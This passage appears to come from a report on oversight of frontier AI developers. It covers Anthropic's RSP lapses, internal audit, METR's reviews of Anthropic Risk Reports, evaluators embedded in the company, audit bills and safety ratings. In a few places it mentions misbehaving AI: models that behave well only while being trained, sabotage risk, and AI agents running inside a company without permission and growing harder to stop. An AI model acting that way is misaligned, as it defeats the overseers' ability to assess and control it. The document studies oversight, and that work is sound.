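Anthropic responded to three of the four by changing the policy. For the missing techniques, it mainly changed what staff did, by starting to track such gaps systematically. Changing the rule was reasonable for the buffer, which nobody could yet calculate. Doubling the three-month deadline was less convincing. Anthropic explained that the three extra days had allowed staff to improve the tests, but that is a reason to ask for an extension beforehand. If the RSO could have granted an extension of up to a week in writing and reported it to the board, Anthropic could have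 kept the three-month deadline and still had better tests.

The missing techniques were probably more important than the delay. One was "best-of-N", in which testers let a model try a task several times and keep its best answer. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Testers who allow only one attempt could therefore greatly overestimate how far a model is from a dangerous threshold. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate of the model's abilities was low, and its staff had disclosed the limitations in an internal report. A compliance team that tracked only dates would have caught the three-day delay but missed this problem, so it needs technical staff to help decide what to monitor.

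The later entries in Anthropic's log, up to May 2026, do not contain a similar list. This is only weak evidence that there were no later lapses, because the RSP now directs Anthropic to describe noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards in its Risk Reports. OpenAI has promised to write a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed its framework under the EU Code of Practice, but it has not promised to publish the plan.

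## Internal audit and outside review

Anthropic assessed its own performance when it reviewed its first year under the RSP. Internal auditors and outside reviewers can provide a second opinion, and how useful that is depends on which question they answer.

### Compliance, effectiveness and acceptability

A reviewer can ask whether staff followed the procedures (compliance), whether the safeguards work (effectiveness), or whether the remaining risk is low enough to accept (acceptability). These questions could apply, for example, to a developer that promises to filter requests for help with biological weapons, test the filter before each release, and have two officers sign the results.

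| Question | What the checker does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Looks for the test record and both signatures | Whether the test was any good |
| Effectiveness | Tries to get past the filter, and checks that it runs on all traffic | Whether the remaining failures matter |
| Acceptability | Weighs the harm those failures could cause against the benefits of release | Whether other people would draw the line in the same place |

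If the test shows that determined users get past the filter once in every 50 attempts, the two officers may accept that rate and sign. A group that makes 500 attempts will then get about ten answers. A compliance auditor will still pass the company, because the test was done on time and both officers signed. The auditor has made no mistake, since the audit did not cover whether ten answers were too many.

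A safeguard can also be documented but not running. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million chats with its models without the bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reviewer who only confirmed that Anthropic had filters and a policy for using them would have missed this, because finding it required checking which traffic the filters covered.

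*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance. Model audits are expensive because they need scarce specialists, and their findings go out of date quickly as users find new ways around the safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper, and their findings stay valid longer because decision rights change less often than models do. A company that wants a clean report at low cost will therefore be tempted to audit its governance instead of its safeguards.

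### Schuett's case for internal audit

The main argument for giving AI companies an internal audit team, the third of the three lines, comes from Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Directors are responsible for overseeing risk, but they work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.
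2. The risks of frontier models are hard to assess, so some of a developer's methods will be flawed.
3. The people who build and test models have strong incentives to release them, so they may overlook or play down the flaws.
4. Internal auditors do not answer to those people, and can tell the board how far to trust their reports.
5. Frontier developers therefore need internal auditors.

OpenAI's directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India from an employee in a hallway, which supports what Schuett writes about directors. Anthropic's testing lacked some techniques in 2024, which supports what he writes about flawed methods. His claim about incentives needs some qualification, which he provides by noting that some developers have a separate team test a model before release and that Anthropic has staff whose job is to show how its alignment methods could fail.

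The argument is weakest on whether auditors could do the job. Schuett concedes that few people understand both auditing and AI, and suggests teaching AI to auditors and auditing to AI governance experts. He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Studies from other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to hire good auditors. Schuett does not claim that an auditor would have changed the outcome of OpenAI's 2023 board crisis.

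Auditors also slow down releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an auditor might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in that work. He argues that such a delay could also benefit the company, and cites the $100 billion that Alphabet lost in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. The example is weaker than it seems, because investors could see Bard's mistakes at once, whereas a flaw in a biology test may stay hidden for years. The market therefore gives executives little reason to welcome an auditor who looks for such flaws.

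A weak audit can be worse than none if directors treat it as a reason to stop asking questions. In a footnote, Schuett mentions the concern that being seen to be audited matters more to an organisation's legitimacy than the substance of the audit. Yet he tells developers that the first to set up internal audit would probably get most of the publicity. A company that hires auditors for publicity has little reason to assign them work that could embarrass it.

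An internal audit can be simple even when its subject is awkward. An auditor at OpenAI could have picked twenty security alerts from the spring of 2026 and traced who heard about each one and what they did. If the sample had included the agents' message board, the audit would have shown whom the warning had reached. But the attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks after the first sighting, so a yearly audit would probably have been too late. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss about two out of three releases. They discuss quarterly and continuous audits as alternatives.

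### Who has internal auditors

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all have internal auditors, whose work a board committee oversees. Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, which was too broad a claim for these four, the largest companies. But their auditors deal with matters such as accounts and computer security, and none of the four appears to have disclosed an internal audit of its AI safety framework.

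Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have described such a team either. In the RSP, Anthropic promises to review its implementation of the policy regularly, but does not say who will do the review or who will read the result. If the RSO's staff do the review and report to the RSO, it is a useful self-check but not an audit.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates Anthropic's stock market listing to November 19, 2026. The listing will push the company towards stronger financial controls, because federal law requires the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. That law does not cover filters or biology tests, and Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require an internal audit function. The EU Code is more likely to lead to an audit of safety, because it suggests that a chief audit executive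 provide assurance to the overseeing body.

### Anthropic's yearly compliance review

Anthropic has promised two kinds of outside check. In the narrower one, a third party reviews about once a year whether the company kept the RSP's main procedural commitments. A reviewer could check whether each Risk Report came out on time and whether the board received its quarterly updates on noncompliance. The policy limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could pass Anthropic even if it badly misjudged a model that year.

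*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reported that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews, and distinguished them from reviews of whether a framework is adequate. Anthropic does not appear to have published a result. The RSP does not require it to, and the LTBT's right to approve reviewers applies only to Risk Reports. Since the review covers dates and procedures, Anthropic could publish most of it without helping an attacker or a competitor.

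### When outsiders must review a Risk Report

External review of the Risk Reports is the broader check, covering effectiveness and acceptability. Anthropic must arrange a review when a report both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, and is "significantly redacted" in its public version. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can each make that finding alone.

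Under this trigger, Anthropic need not commission a review if it publishes a report on a highly capable model with few redactions, however poor the reasoning. Outsiders can then criticise the report, but nobody has to respond. GovAI objected that the conditions were narrow and that outside them Anthropic would be assessing its own work. Since April 2026 the LTBT has been able to fill this gap by requesting a review of any report, or part of one, which may be public or private.

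Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it is being trained. They should have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue and reputation. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

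The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trustees getting it, with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and the redactions. By then the chief executive and the RSO have normally made their decision, so if a reviewer finds a serious error, people will usually be using the model already. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review happen before the board's, and may require that later.

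### What the reviewers found

METR has done most of the completed reviews. METR (2025) examined a pilot report on sabotage in October 2025 and found the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

The most revealing review concerns the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several problems with that survey:

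- On whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box.
- Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, but not the people whose answers implied less risk.
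- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of research. That evidence is sensible, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. Had METR reviewed the same report before the release, it would have had much less reason to agree.

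METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey as a result of the review. But the review was slow. METR began on March 6 and published METR (2026) nine weeks later, on May 8. The conclusions did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had developed by then.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A week later, Mowshowitz summarized METR's position in a heading as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

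Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May and October reviews but did not, and METR reported no redactions in either. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked. Anthropic promises reviewers more freedom under the RSP's full procedure, which allows them to publish anything except confidential information.

The Next Web and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, both pointed out that the trustees had not used their new power by the time the August report came out. Mowshowitz thought they should use it at least next time. The August report gave them a good reason to, because it withheld an incident from the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model. According to The Next Web, Claude rated the incident important and advised that Anthropic could publish it in some form.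 Under the RSP, an external reviewer is supposed to judge whether a redaction is justified, and that reviewer's judgment would be more convincing than Claude's.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR more non-public information and editorial independence than it had received in earlier work. METR examined the risk of AI agents operating inside a company without its permission, and expected such agents to become substantially harder to stop within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

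### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to placing outside evaluators within the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord, which promises an outside auditor. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's.

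Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
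| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge in public |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to sell AI services to large companies, so its incentives differ from those of a non-profit. Anthropic should not rely on Faculty for a review that has to meet the RSP's independence requirements.

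Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would not be able to silence METR's team. Anthropic has no veto over what the team publishes, but it can require narrow redactions. It also withholds customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information, so the evaluators might not see the findings of an incident investigation if Anthropic ran it through its lawyers.

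Letting evaluators work inside the company could solve the timing problem. They could question a survey before anyone relies on it, whereas METR spent two months in the spring analysing one that Anthropic had already used. But working close to the risk assessors may also make evaluators less critical. Bank supervisors face the same difficulty with examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for the government, however, and a bank cannot choose them in the way Anthropic chose METR.

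OpenAI does not appear to have announced evaluators with comparable access. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic had since become more flexible. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access. Those would be good terms to look for in any agreement OpenAI signs.

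### Audit laws

A company can end an audit that it arranged voluntarily. Illinois's SB 315 would remove that choice for developers with more than $500 million in revenue by requiring yearly audits from 2028. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked whether the developer had complied with the statute and whether its internal controls worked, including whether senior staff had the authority to ensure compliance. The developer would have published a redacted audit report, and the attorney general could have demanded the full version.

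Two other California bills concern auditors. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors, set rules on their independence and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It would not require any developer to hire an auditor. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits brought by people harmed by their models.

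The reward in SB 813 would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. A similar problem arose with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning auditors to companies and rotating them every few years.

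Legislators also have to decide what auditors must assess. Compliance is the easiest to write into law, because auditors can compare a company's conduct with a text. But if that text is the company's own framework, an audit law would strengthen the incentive SB 53 already gives companies to put their precise commitments in other documents. To avoid this, a legislature could require auditors to test the main safeguards directly and send their findings to both the regulator and the board.

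### Ratings from public documents

Outsiders with no internal access can still compare what companies publish. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade developers in six areas, using public evidence and a voluntary company survey. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received an A− for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C− and Google DeepMind a D. No company scored above C+ overall.

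SaferAI rates how well companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that work. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. It rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas the Future of Life Institute rated Meta well below. The two groups measure different things, so both could be right, but a director should not treat either score as a measurement of danger. Both sets of scores predate OpenAI's restructuring, version 3.0 of the RSP and Anthropic's listing.

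Ratings like these reward disclosure, which is useful because companies must publish something to improve their grades. They are much less informative about conduct. A rater can confirm that OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group but not how often management overrules it. A company that has good procedures but keeps them private may also get an unfairly low score.

Disclosing a problem can count against a company. The public knows about the 133 million unfiltered chats because Anthropic disclosed them, partly, it said, to prompt other developers to check their own systems. A developer that never checked its filters against its traffic would have nothing to disclose and would look safer to anyone reading its documents.
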